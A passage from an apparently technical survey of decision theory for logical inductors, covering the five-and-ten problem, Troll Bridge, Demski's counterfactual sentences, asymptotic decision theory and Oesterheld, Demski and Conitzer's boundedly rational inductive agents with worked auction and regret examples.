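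The ratio also needs a correction, because A may be hard to refute only when the disproof requires long but routine logical steps. Suppose that X and Y are each easy to refute, but showing that A implies that X or Y holds takes a very long argument. Their ratios could then add up to less than 1, which the other conditions do not allow. The author therefore replaces the denominator with the shortest disproof of A that can use, as an extra assumption, any one statement that follows from A by simple logic. The author expects suitable values to exist for every A that simple logic alone cannot refute, but had not managed to prove that the last condition is compatible with the rest.

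#### Why the values need not be probabilities

Suppose that exactly one of four events must happen. The conditions allow a value of 1/2 for each event, for each pair ("one of these two happens") and for each group of three. The values of an event and its opposite still add up to 1, and no group has a higher value than the sum of its parts. But the values of the four events add up to 2, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

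A market that quoted probabilities would lose money here. There are four groups of three events, and each event belongs to three groups, so the groups' probabilities always add up to 3. But the groups' values add up to only 2. A trader who sells one share in each group collects 3 and pays out 2, whatever the probabilities are. To avoid this loss, the market has to quote prices that, like the values, are not probabilities.

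This makes it harder to compare actions. Suppose an action could pay 0, 0.5 or 1, and each payoff has a value of 1/2. Multiplying each payoff by its value and adding gives 0.75. Ordinary logical induction instead uses a bundle of shares, which here holds half a share in "the payoff is above 0" and half a share in "the payoff is above 0.5". Each pair of payoffs can also have a value of 1/2, in which case the bundle is worth 0.5. The two methods always agree for probabilities, but here the agent would need a further reason to prefer one.

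Proof lengths may also be a poor guide. When a commenter suggested a similar test to cousin_it in 2011, cousin_it replied that someone could lead the agent into traps based on Löb's theorem by tampering with the formal system to make chosen proofs longer. Eisenstat's counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture works without such tampering. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by using a different measure of distance between statements, but a later note on the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

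Eisenstat's original counterexample includes a case in which the agent searches only for proofs up to a length limit. The proof that crossing leads to disaster stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that crossing would go well must be longer than the limit. So must any proof that the agent does not cross, since that would immediately prove "if the agent crosses, all goes well". Suppose the limit is a billion symbols and the proof of disaster takes 10,000. The ratio for "the agent crosses safely" is then about 0.00001, so *Counterfactual Induction* would apparently still make the agent almost certain that the bridge will blow up.

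## The view that untaken actions need bets that are not called off

Bets on the ten pay out only if the agent takes the ten, so they are called off and the stakes returned when the agent takes the five. A market could also trade in sentences about what would happen if the agent took the ten, and keep bets on those sentences open, without returning the stakes, when the agent takes the five.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds sentences of the form C(A|B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true", to the language of a logical inductor. Each of these sentences has its own price, so the agent doesn't have to divide one price by another and can value the ten even when it is certain that it will take the five. The agent takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without forced exploration or the chicken rule.

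One axiom connects these sentences to events: if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true. If the agent takes the ten and gets 1, the axiom refutes the sentence "if the agent took the ten, it would get nothing". If the agent takes the five, the axiom does not constrain that sentence, which is never settled as true or false.

The axiom can refute a counterfactual sentence but cannot confirm one. For "it would get 1" to be true when the agent takes the ten and gets 1, the designer must also require that either C(A|B) or C(not A|B) be true. Demski is wary of adding many rules like this, because an agent that can predict its own behaviour has to suppose things that contradict logic, and too much ordinary logic inside C could make that impossible.

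These rules allow very different opinions about untaken actions. Demski compares the rules to the laws of probability, which require the chances of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but do not determine how likely rain is. He calls the resulting theory permissive causal decision theory. An agent following this theory can still experiment when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it, and it can avoid an action it suspects is a trap.

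### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem

Demski rejects the permissive theory, partly because of how an agent following it learns in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. In each round, a small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the big box. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes only the big box.

Traders back one of two hypotheses. Under the physical hypothesis, the boxes are already full or empty, so taking one box would yield 10p on average and taking both would yield 1 + 10p. Under the logical hypothesis, the prediction always matches the choice, so taking one box would yield 10 and taking both would yield 1.

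| p | Physical: one box | Physical: both boxes | Logical: one box | Logical: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The agent always gets $10 when it takes one box and $1 when it takes both, so the logical hypothesis is right about every action the agent takes. When p is 0 or 1, the physical hypothesis is also right about the action taken. The two then disagree only about the other action, so those rounds provide no evidence for one over the other.

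The hypotheses make different predictions when the market gives both actions a substantial probability. It does so when the two actions look about equally good to the agent, counting what it might learn from each. At p = 0.5, the physical hypothesis is off by $5 whichever action the agent takes, so its backers ought to lose money.

Suppose traders who back the physical hypothesis hold most of the market's money and set the prices at 5 for the one-box bet and 6 for the two-box bet. A trader who backs the logical hypothesis buys a unit of the one-box bet and sells a unit of the two-box bet. If the agent takes one box and finds $10, the one-box price must move to 10, and the trader gains 5. But the $10 also shows that the big box was full. On the physical hypothesis, the agent would have got $11 by taking both boxes, so the two-box price moves from 6 to 11 and the trader loses 5. The agent doesn't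 take both boxes in that round, so no observation will ever bring the two-box price back down.

| Agent's choice | Unit for one box, bought at 5 | Unit for both boxes, sold at 6 | Total | Total if bets on the other action were refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Both boxes | −5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Betting on only one of the actions does not help. A unit for one box costs 10p and will be worth 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also 10p. A trader can profit only by predicting the agent's choice better than the market does, which requires no view about the boxes.

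With ordinary conditional bets, the same trader would win $5 in every such round. The refunds protect this trader by cancelling the half of the position that the market would otherwise settle using its own prices, whereas in the case of the untaken ten they protected the enforcing trader. Counterfactual sentences would not stop the enforcing trader either if traders had to value their open shares at market prices. If the enforcing trader has enough money to hold the price of "the ten would have paid 1" at 0.1 today and tomorrow, a trader who buys at 0.1 can only sell at 0.1.

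Garrabrant and colleagues' definition of exploitation is stricter, because it values open shares in every plausible world. After the agent takes one box, a world in which both boxes would have yielded $1 remains plausible, and in that world the trader has gained $10. If the market used exactly the physical prices, the trader would risk nothing and could gain without limit, which the criterion forbids. To satisfy the criterion, the market must keep some weight on the logical hypothesis, but a little is enough. With a weight of 1%, the prices become $5.05 and $5.95, and the trader loses 10 cents a round in the worlds where the physical hypothesis is true. Those losses grow without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

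Demski leaves open whether a cleverer trader could do better. He also reports that Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs as reasonable. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it could think that the predictor pays $10 for experiments and would pay nothing for one-boxing done for its own sake. The agent can't test this belief, because while it holds the belief, it will never take one box for any other reason. Demski grants that nobody could learn the truth in such a world. He still wants a rule that lets an agent learn from experiments in ordinary cases, and he thinks the physical hypothesis hinders this.

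### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski has a more general objection to the permissive theory. He argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. In the Newcomb example at p = 0.5, the physical hypothesis gives taking both boxes a counterfactual expectation of 6. The conditional expectation is 1, because the agent knows that whenever it takes both boxes it gets $1. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

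1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a ticket for $2. If the agent takes both boxes and receives U, the ticket pays 6 − U, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent judges bets about the future by its conditional expectations, so it values the ticket at 0.5 × (6 − 1) = $2.50 and buys it.
2. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1.
3. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took both boxes, it would expect the ticket to pay 6 − 6 = 0, and if it took one box, the ticket would pay nothing. Either way, it prefers to sell.

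The agent has lost $1 whatever it does. It learned nothing between the two offers, and the bookmaker used no information that the agent lacked.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument. It describes a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, then extends the example to a series of choices in which the loss is certain. The paper concludes that causal decision theory is mistaken. Demski concludes more narrowly that an agent may choose by its counterfactual expectations if they agree with its conditional expectations.

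#### Actions the agent almost never takes

The argument gets weaker as the action becomes less likely. The agent will pay for the ticket only up to the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations. In the Newcomb example, this comes to

(1 − p) × (1 + 10p − 1) = 10p(1 − p).

A similar ticket on taking one box has the same value. The bookmaker can win almost $2.50 at p = 0.5, about 10 cents at p = 0.01, and about a tenth of a cent at p = 0.0001.

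Such small losses matter less for a logical inductor, which only has to avoid losing without limit. If the chance that the agent takes one box in round n is 1/n², starting from round 2, the bookmaker wins less than $6 over all rounds, even though the two expectations for one-boxing keep moving further apart. If the chance is 1/n, the winnings grow without limit, but reach only about $127 after a million rounds.

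At a probability of exactly zero, the conditional expectation is undefined and the agent will not pay anything for the ticket. Demski considers reversing the trade, so that the bookmaker pays the agent to accept a ticket and later charges the agent to cancel it. The bookmaker then profits only if the agent takes the action it was certain not to take, so this is not a Dutch book. The argument therefore does not apply to the agent that always takes the five. It does apply to actions that the agent keeps taking fairly often, but refunded bets already correct false prices on those actions.

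There is also reason to doubt that the two expectations should agree when an action is rare. In a comment on an earlier version of the argument, Diffractor describes an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. The agent plans to go left, and would go right mainly if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that damage would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Its conditional expectation for the right path is therefore about −1,010, but its counterfactual expectation is −10. The counterfactual expectation seems the better guide for deciding where to go.

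Diffractor also objected that a bet large enough to make the agent go right would change the problem, since going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered with bets too small to affect the choice. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the bookmaker can sell the agent a promise to pay 2 units if it goes right because of a ray. The bookmaker charges a millionth of a unit for the promise and then buys it back for a tenth of that price, so the agent loses nine ten-millionths of a unit. This preserves the Dutch book, but such a small loss is a weak reason to replace −10 with −1,010. Demski accepts that a disagreement becomes easier to defend as the action becomes less probable.

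Demski responds that the permissive theory's rare actions should not stay rare. If an agent's two expectations for an action differ widely, the agent has a reason to try it, because learning which expectation is right may be very valuable. This works for an agent that cares enough about the future and does not fear a trap. An agent that fears a trap may never reconcile its two expectations, and Demski thinks it would be right not to experiment.

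### Counterfactuals with more constraints

Demski wants counterfactual expectations to end up equal to conditional ones without being computed from them. If they were computed from conditional expectations, they would follow every proof about the agent's actions, and the agent would refuse to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge. He calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory. It would keep the sentences C(A|B) and add axioms strong enough to make the two kinds of expectation converge when the agent gets good feedback. The logical hypothesis would then win in the repeated Newcomb's problem.

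Demski does not say what the axioms are. One obvious candidate is that a proof of "if B, then A" establishes C(A|B), but this is too strong because it brings back the Troll Bridge failure. The axiom he starts with is too weak because it lets the physical hypothesis dominate. He does not show that any set of axioms lies between the two. A commenter on the post suspected that a new troll could exploit whatever rules the counterfactuals follow by blowing up the bridge if those rules are inconsistent. Demski replied that the rules can be too weak for the troll's argument to work.

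#### Conditional bets that ignore proofs

Demski's other idea is to return to refunded bets but change how the market makes them. Because traders build ordinary conditional bets out of shares, a proof that crossing the bridge yields −10 lowers the conditional estimate to −10 even if the agent has never had a bad crossing. He would make the conditional bet a basic contract that traders cannot take apart, so its price would not have to follow the proof. A trader who sold the contract because of the proof would make money only if the agent crossed and got −10.

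In the Newcomb example, such contracts would let the logical hypothesis win its $5 a round. Demski expects the agent to still need the chicken rule, because a bet that is always refunded gives no usable value for an action with probability zero. He also recognises that the proposal is unusual. Philosophers have defined conditional probabilities for conditions with probability zero without using division, but they generally keep the usual formula wherever it applies, while Demski's contracts could depart from it even in those cases.

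Suppose the contract values crossing at +10 and ordinary shares value it at −10. A trader who buys at −10 and sells at +10 gains 20 whenever the agent crosses. If the agent keeps crossing, this trade pulls the two prices together. If it never crosses, both bets lapse and the gap can last. The contract therefore leaves beliefs about untaken actions as unconstrained as Garrabrant's original market does. It also removes one protection, because its price does not respond to proofs, whereas a proof that the ten pays 1 would stop the enforcing trader from holding down an estimate built from ordinary shares.

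Demski recalls that somebody may once have worked out a contract like this for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it. He published both ideas as suggestions for further work and said he had constructed neither. Commenters later asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics, and one offered a different theory of counterfactuals, not yet fully formalised.

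He also mentions that bets could be settled from outside the market, by a human supervisor who tells the agent what an untaken action would have led to. People could not do this for every option in every decision, but they could focus on estimates that look badly wrong, such as the enforcing trader's price for the ten, which would be easy to spot. For actions whose results people cannot foresee, their feedback would be another prevailing opinion.

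#### Training traders on the action taken

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes giving the traders a possible action as input. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) For each action, the traders submit the trades they would make if the agent took it, and the market produces a separate set of beliefs. The agent compares these sets and acts. The market then scores the traders only on the trades they submitted for the action the agent took.

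This avoids dividing by small probabilities, because the agent reads its estimate for the ten from the beliefs produced for that action. But a trader could submit accurate trades for the five and absurd ones for the ten. If the agent always takes the five, this trader has the same record as one whose trades are accurate for both. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline for other proposals.

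### Valuing strategies inside a model

Asymptotic decision theory replaces bets about untaken actions with bets about models of the world. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a model is a program that takes a strategy as its input and returns a payoff, possibly a random one. The agent has a finite list of models and a finite list of strategies. In each round it does the following:

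1. It uses a logical inductor to estimate what each model would return if given the agent itself as the strategy. It rejects the model if this differs from the payoff it expects in reality by more than a certain tolerance, which shrinks over time. The write-up calls this test the reality filter.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates the payoff of the strategy that seems best in that model.
3. It picks the model with the highest such payoff and acts on that model's best strategy.

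A model is a program, so anyone can run it, many times if it is random, to see what it returns for "take the ten". Bets on the result therefore settle even if the agent never takes the ten, and the enforcing trader would lose its money if it misstated what a model returns. But running a model does not show whether the model is right about the ten. The agent deals with this by being optimistic.

Suppose the agent has three models of the choice between the five and the ten. They agree about the five, so all of them pass the filter as long as the agent keeps taking the five.

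| Model | Payoff of the five | Payoff of the ten | Result of the filter if the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $5 | $10 | Passes |
| Pessimistic | $5 | $0 | Fails |
| Exaggerated | $5 | $20 | Fails |

The agent first follows the exaggerated model, which predicts the highest payoff, and takes the ten. It gets $10, less than the model predicted, so the model fails the filter. The agent then follows the accurate model, which predicts more than $5 for the ten, and keeps taking the ten. It never follows the pessimistic model, because another surviving model always predicts a higher payoff. The agent therefore tries the ten without forced exploration.

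The method also handles the version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, where an agent learns from unpredictable trials to take both boxes. Running the strategy "always take one box" in a model of the whole situation can show that the predictor would expect it and fill the big box. If the agent comes to use that model, it takes one box.

#### Defects of the method

Optimism fails if the list of models is infinite. In the write-up's example, a button gives the agent an electric shock every time it is pressed. One model predicts a single shock and then a reward on every later press, another predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on. However often the agent has been shocked, some model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. With a finite list, the agent eventually stops. But if a single press does permanent damage, one wrong model that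 predicts a reward is enough to cause it. The theory also treats each choice separately, so it has no natural way to plan a sequence of actions.

Another defect appears even when the models are right about untaken actions. An opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is also pretty, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the agent. The agent can check afterwards what each box contained, and always finds that the other box would have paid more. It ends up taking each box about half the time and earns about $5 a round. A simple program that always took the plain box would earn about $500 a round from the same boxes. The agent correctly estimates what that program would earn, but can't earn the same by copying it, because the opponent would foresee the change.

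An earlier paper on the theory claimed to prove that picking the best strategy in a model does at least as well as every strategy on the list. According to the write-up, this theorem is false, and the counterexamples include an ordinary game in which two players using the same strategy win if they make the same move. "Always left" and "always right" both win every time. The paper's rule mixes equally good strategies in equal parts, so the players match only half the time.

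The write-up proposes to exclude unfair problems by using only "regret-free" models, in which the agent could not expect to do better by choosing its strategies to suit some other model. The author conjectures that if every model on the list is regret-free, the agent learns to do at least as well as the best-strategy rule does in any model that keeps passing the filter. Attempts to prove and disprove this have failed, and the author suspects it is false.

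The most promising counterexample is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. Researchers had set the theory aside for a while because they thought two agents using it would crash. According to the write-up, that argument is mistaken because a model that predicts the other driver will swerve fails the filter once the crashes begin. But with a different pair of models, the agent seems to switch between them unpredictably and earn less than either model predicts. Both models pass the filter because they give the same answer when the agent itself is the strategy. The write-up does not manage to show that both are regret-free, so the conjecture remains open.

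## The view that decisions should be tested instead of beliefs

The responses so far all try to improve the agent's estimate of what the ten would pay. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead propose a standard for decisions. They cite Garrabrant's example as the reason an agent can't simply maximise expected utility at a logical inductor's prices. In each round of their setting, the agent chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for its choice. The options it passes over have no defined reward, so the standard cannot refer to one.

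An agent that meets the standard is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Roughly, a BRIA must test any efficient decision rule whose predicted rewards keep exceeding what the agent expects to earn. It may go on ignoring the rule only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions.

### Promises, tests and records

In each round, a BRIA makes a choice and estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis is a program with the same two outputs. Its choice is a recommendation to the agent, and its estimate is a promise. "Take the ten, get 1" is a hypothesis, and so is a long program that recommends different options on different days. The standard is relative to a fixed set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

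The first requirement is no overestimation. Over the first T rounds, the agent's average overestimate is

(sum of estimates − sum of rewards) / T,

and in the limit this must not stay above zero. Estimates may be too low.

The second requirement, coverage, is defined using three other terms. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the tests so far. The agent covers a hypothesis if the agent rejects it in only finitely many rounds, or if its record falls without limit as the rejections continue.

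In the five-and-ten problem, suppose an agent always takes the five and correctly estimates its reward as 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten, get 1" outpromises the agent every day. The agent has never tested this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record is zero and the agent fails the coverage requirement. The agent could stop rejecting the hypothesis by raising its estimate to 1, but if it still took the five, it would overestimate by 0.5 a day. To meet the coverage requirement without overestimating, the agent must take the ten nearly every day.

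Each requirement is weak without the other. An agent can avoid overestimating on average by always taking the five and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. The requirement to cover every hypothesis is also easy to meet alone, because an agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis and so covers them all without testing any.

In this scheme, a hypothesis outputs only a recommended option and a promised reward for that option. A hypothesis that recommends the five because the ten pays nothing therefore has the same outputs as one that simply recommends the five and promises 0.5. Neither can lower what another hypothesis promises for the ten, so the scheme has no equivalent of the enforcing trader's sales of bets on the ten.

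#### Why hypotheses need to make promises

A simpler rule would be to try several policies and follow the one that has earned the most. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why this fails. Suppose an agent chooses between 0.3 and 0.4 on even days and between 0.6 and 0.9 on odd days, and receives the number it picks. One policy always picks the larger number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest number. If the agent tries the first policy only on even days and the second only on odd days, the first earns 0.4 on average and the second earns 0.6. The agent would then prefer the second policy, even though it earns the same as the first on even days and less on odd days.

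Promises let the agent compare policies that faced different options in their tests, because it checks each policy's results against what that policy promised for the days it was tested. The first policy can promise 0.4 on even days and 0.9 on odd days, and it keeps both promises whenever the agent tests it. The second can truthfully promise only 0.6 on odd days.

Random testing would also remove the bias, as it does in a randomised trial, but Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard that does not require the agent to have a source of randomness. They show that for any deterministic testing schedule, some sequence of problems makes a comparison of average rewards misleading.

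### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero.

1. Each hypothesis bids the amount it promises, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
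4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that no run of bad luck excludes it forever. The total allowance given to all hypotheses in a round, averaged over rounds, must also shrink to zero. One rule that meets both conditions gives the i-th hypothesis on the list an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n.

This construction meets the first requirement because no hypothesis can bid more money than it has. Winners pay only with money from rewards and allowances, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the total allowances. With the rule above, the allowances for the first million rounds add up to about 24.

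The coverage argument starts from a hypothesis that outpromises the agent in infinitely many rounds.

1. The hypothesis must keep winning auctions. If it stopped, its allowances would eventually bring its account above 1, and from then on it could bid its whole promise. The agent's estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis could never outpromise the agent again.
2. Whenever it outpromises the agent, its account must hold less than it promises, and therefore less than 1.
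3. Its account always holds at least its total allowance plus its record, because it never pays more than it promised.
4. Its total allowance grows without limit. For the account to stay below 1 in the rounds of rejection, the record must sink without limit.

If a hypothesis always delivers at least the reward it promises, its record never falls below zero. Its account therefore grows until it can always bid in full, and after that the agent cannot reject it.

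#### The auction in the five-and-ten problem

Suppose the hypothesis "take the five, get 0.5" is first on the list and "take the ten, get 1" is second. In round 1 all bids are zero, and we can assume the tie goes to the first hypothesis.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Five | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Five | 0.5 |
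| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | Five | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | Ten | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | Ten | 1 |

After four allowances, the second hypothesis has (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 ≈ 0.521, enough to outbid 0.5. It pays 0.521 and receives 1, so it can bid 1 in the next round. From then on, it pays 1 and receives 1 in each round it wins.

The wait depends heavily on the order of the list. If the same hypothesis comes fifth, and those before it all recommend the five and promise 0.5, its allowances are 1/25, 1/50, 1/75 and so on. Their sum exceeds 0.5 only after 150,661 rounds, and by then the agent has given up about 75,000 in reward. For a hypothesis in tenth place, the wait would be about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

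These waits apply to the simplest version, in which infinitely many hypotheses receive an allowance from the start. To make the agent computable, Oesterheld and colleagues let each hypothesis join only after the round that matches its place on the list. The second hypothesis must then save for 17 rounds and the fifth for about 1.5 million.

A rich opponent can only delay the ten. Suppose a hypothesis starts with $27, as the enforcing trader did, and always recommends the five. Once the other hypothesis can bid 1, this one has to bid 1 too and win the ties to keep choosing the action. It then pays 1 and receives 0.5 each round, so its money lasts for little more than 50 rounds. The enforcing trader could repeat its bets forever because the market returned its stakes each day, whereas the opponent in the auction has to pay every day to choose the action.

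### Payoffs that a BRIA learns to get

The main theorem concerns options with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in every round an efficient program can identify an option and compute an amount L that the agent is sure to receive if it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward in the limit is at least the average of these amounts. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option with a promised reward of L. The agent always receives the promised reward when it takes the option, so its estimate must reach L in all but finitely many rounds. A BRIA also cannot overestimate its rewards on average, which gives the bound.

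For the ten, L is 1. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box always brings the larger prize, so a BRIA learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory in such cases. The theorem also protects the agent from bookmakers in the long run, because an agent that can always walk away with a certain amount will on average leave with at least that much.

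The theorem also applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a problem that an agent who knows everything about logic cannot handle. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values and always took the better one would contradict itself. If it was going to take the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it estimates only the value of the option it takes. The risky option pays 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe one.

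Eisenstat's proof-based remedy did not cover payoffs that an agent must learn from experience. BRIAs can learn some such payoffs. Suppose that on day t the agent can have either a fixed amount x or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. The agent cannot compute such remote digits, which appear to be evenly split between 0 and 1. Consider the hypothesis "take the digit, get 0.49". If the tests have no connection with the digits, the hypothesis's record improves by about 0.01 per test on average, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. The same holds for promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499. In the limit, the agent takes the digit on nearly all days when x is below 0.5 and the fixed amount on nearly all days when x is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for payoffs that are random or that, in a certain sense, no program as fast as the agent can distinguish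 from random ones.

A BRIA provably has to be slower than the hypotheses it covers, except in trivial cases. If a hypothesis had time to compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then repeatedly reject the hypothesis without ever testing it.

### The cost and the limits of the tests

To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the action it recommends, so each test is also a trial of that action. These trials are more selective than forced exploration. Once a BRIA expects a reward of 1 from taking the ten, no hypothesis can predict a higher reward, and coverage no longer requires the agent to take the five. Garrabrant's exploring agent, by contrast, takes the five on about 1% of days forever.

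The auction can still sometimes lead the agent to take the five by mistake. Suppose the third hypothesis on the list is "take the five, get 1". Its allowances let it bid 1 after about 4,550 rounds. If it wins the tie, it pays 1, receives 0.5, and cannot bid 1 again until about round 410,000. In the first million rounds, all the hypotheses' allowances together could pay for about 50 such mistakes, while forced exploration with ε = 0.01 would produce about 10,000.

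Selective tests are no safer when some actions are traps. A hypothesis that promises a reward of 1 for pressing Demski's button outpromises any agent with a lower estimate. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, coverage requires the agent to press the button.

The standard is also myopic, in that only the reward in the current round counts. Oesterheld and colleagues allow today's choice to affect tomorrow's options, but a BRIA learns to ignore this. It will prefer an option that yields a reward of 0.5 today to one that yields 0.4 and improves every later round.

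The requirements concern averages in the limit, so they do not constrain any finite number of decisions. The standard allows the wait of 150,661 rounds for the fifth hypothesis, and would allow any longer wait. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a standard that a general agent can meet.

#### Tests at unrepresentative times

Coverage requires tests, but they don't have to take place under normal conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round.

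Dividing the earlier payoffs by 4 gives each player 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection, and gives a lone defector 1. Suppose two BRIAs cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate 0.5. The hypothesis "defect, get 0.9" always promises more than this. They test it only in the remaining rounds, and whenever one player tests it, the other defects. Each test yields 0.25 instead of the promised 0.9, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.65. The agents can therefore reject it forever, although defecting while the other player cooperated would have yielded 1. The promise cannot be lower only in test rounds, because the players choose those rounds together at random.

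The earlier exploring agent learned to defect because its opponent could not foresee its trials, whereas here the opponent helps arrange them. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In this game that guaranteed amount is 0.25, so the standard allows an average of 0.26 each as well as 0.75.

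### Regret as a rival standard

Researchers who study learning usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it obtained than a comparison policy would have. In their standard model, the multi-armed bandit, the agent sees only the reward of the option it picks, but the problem also defines a reward for every other option. In one version, experts recommend actions to the agent, much as hypotheses do to a BRIA. Researchers usually require the agent's average regret relative to every expert to fall to zero.

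Exp4, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, meets this requirement if the agent can randomise independently of how the environment sets the rewards. It gives each expert a weight, picks an action at random according to the weighted advice, and raises the weights of experts whose advice does well. It uses the same inverse-probability weighting as decision markets to correct for options it rarely takes, so an expert who recommends the ten gains weight even if the algorithm seldom takes the ten.

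Without independent randomness, no agent can meet the requirement in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option pays 0.5, and the risky option pays 1 in exactly the rounds when the agent takes the safe one, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the safe option in a share f of all rounds therefore earns an average of f/2 per round. If we hold the payoffs fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5 per round, and always taking the risky one would have earned f. The agent's regret per round is the larger of these two amounts, minus f/2, which is at least 0.25. An agent that reaches this minimum by taking the safe option half the time earns only 0.25 per round. A BRIA earns 0.5 per round, although its regret is also 0.5.

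Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomise well enough in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need to know its source code, the exact state of its machine and any random input from its sensors. They still find it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on an agent's ability to randomise. They raise the same objection to repairing Garrabrant's agent with random trials, though they conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with pseudorandom choices.

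#### When less regret means less reward

Their other objection applies even to agents that can randomise. It uses a variant of Newcomb's problem with two options, A and B. Let p be the probability that the agent takes A. The payoffs are

A: 1/4 + p/2

B: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4.

As in the original problem, B is the better option at any given p, but both options pay more to an agent that is likely to take A. The agent takes B with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

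1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

The best comparison policy always takes B. The agent takes A with probability p and falls short of that policy by p/4 each time it does, so its expected regret is p²/4.

| p | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Agent's expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both reward and regret rise as p goes from 0 to 1. An agent that minimises regret therefore never takes A and earns 0.25, the lowest reward available. Its regret is zero because never taking A makes A worth less. Oesterheld and colleagues add that if B gave the same reward as A, every agent would have zero regret, though always taking A would still earn three times as much as never taking it.

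A BRIA that uses the auction does not randomise, so p is either 0 or 1 in each round. Taking A then always gives a payoff of 0.75, and by the payoff theorem the agent must receive at least that much on average.

A bandit theorist can reply that this calculation misapplies regret. This kind of regret compares policies against one fixed set of rewards, but here the rewards change with the policy. The natural fix is to treat each value of p as a separate arm, so that minimising regret means maximising reward. The arm p = 1 gives a reward of 0.75 and the arm p = 0 gives 0.25, so an agent that always takes B has a regret of 0.5.

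Bandit theory also allows more than one standard of comparison. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that work on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. They cite a proof that, in some problems with many steps per episode, this regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore compare the agent with the highest reward that an action can guarantee. Their framework also lets an "action" be a whole policy for an episode, which is the kind of repair the Newcomb variant needs.

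The reply addresses the objection that low regret must mean low reward. But it again makes the standard depend on what the agent would have earned under a policy it did not follow, which Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to avoid. The agent can learn this from experience only if it adopts the policy openly enough for the predictor to respond to it, and Garrabrant's unpredictable trials do not meet that condition.

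### Deriving standards of belief from success in action

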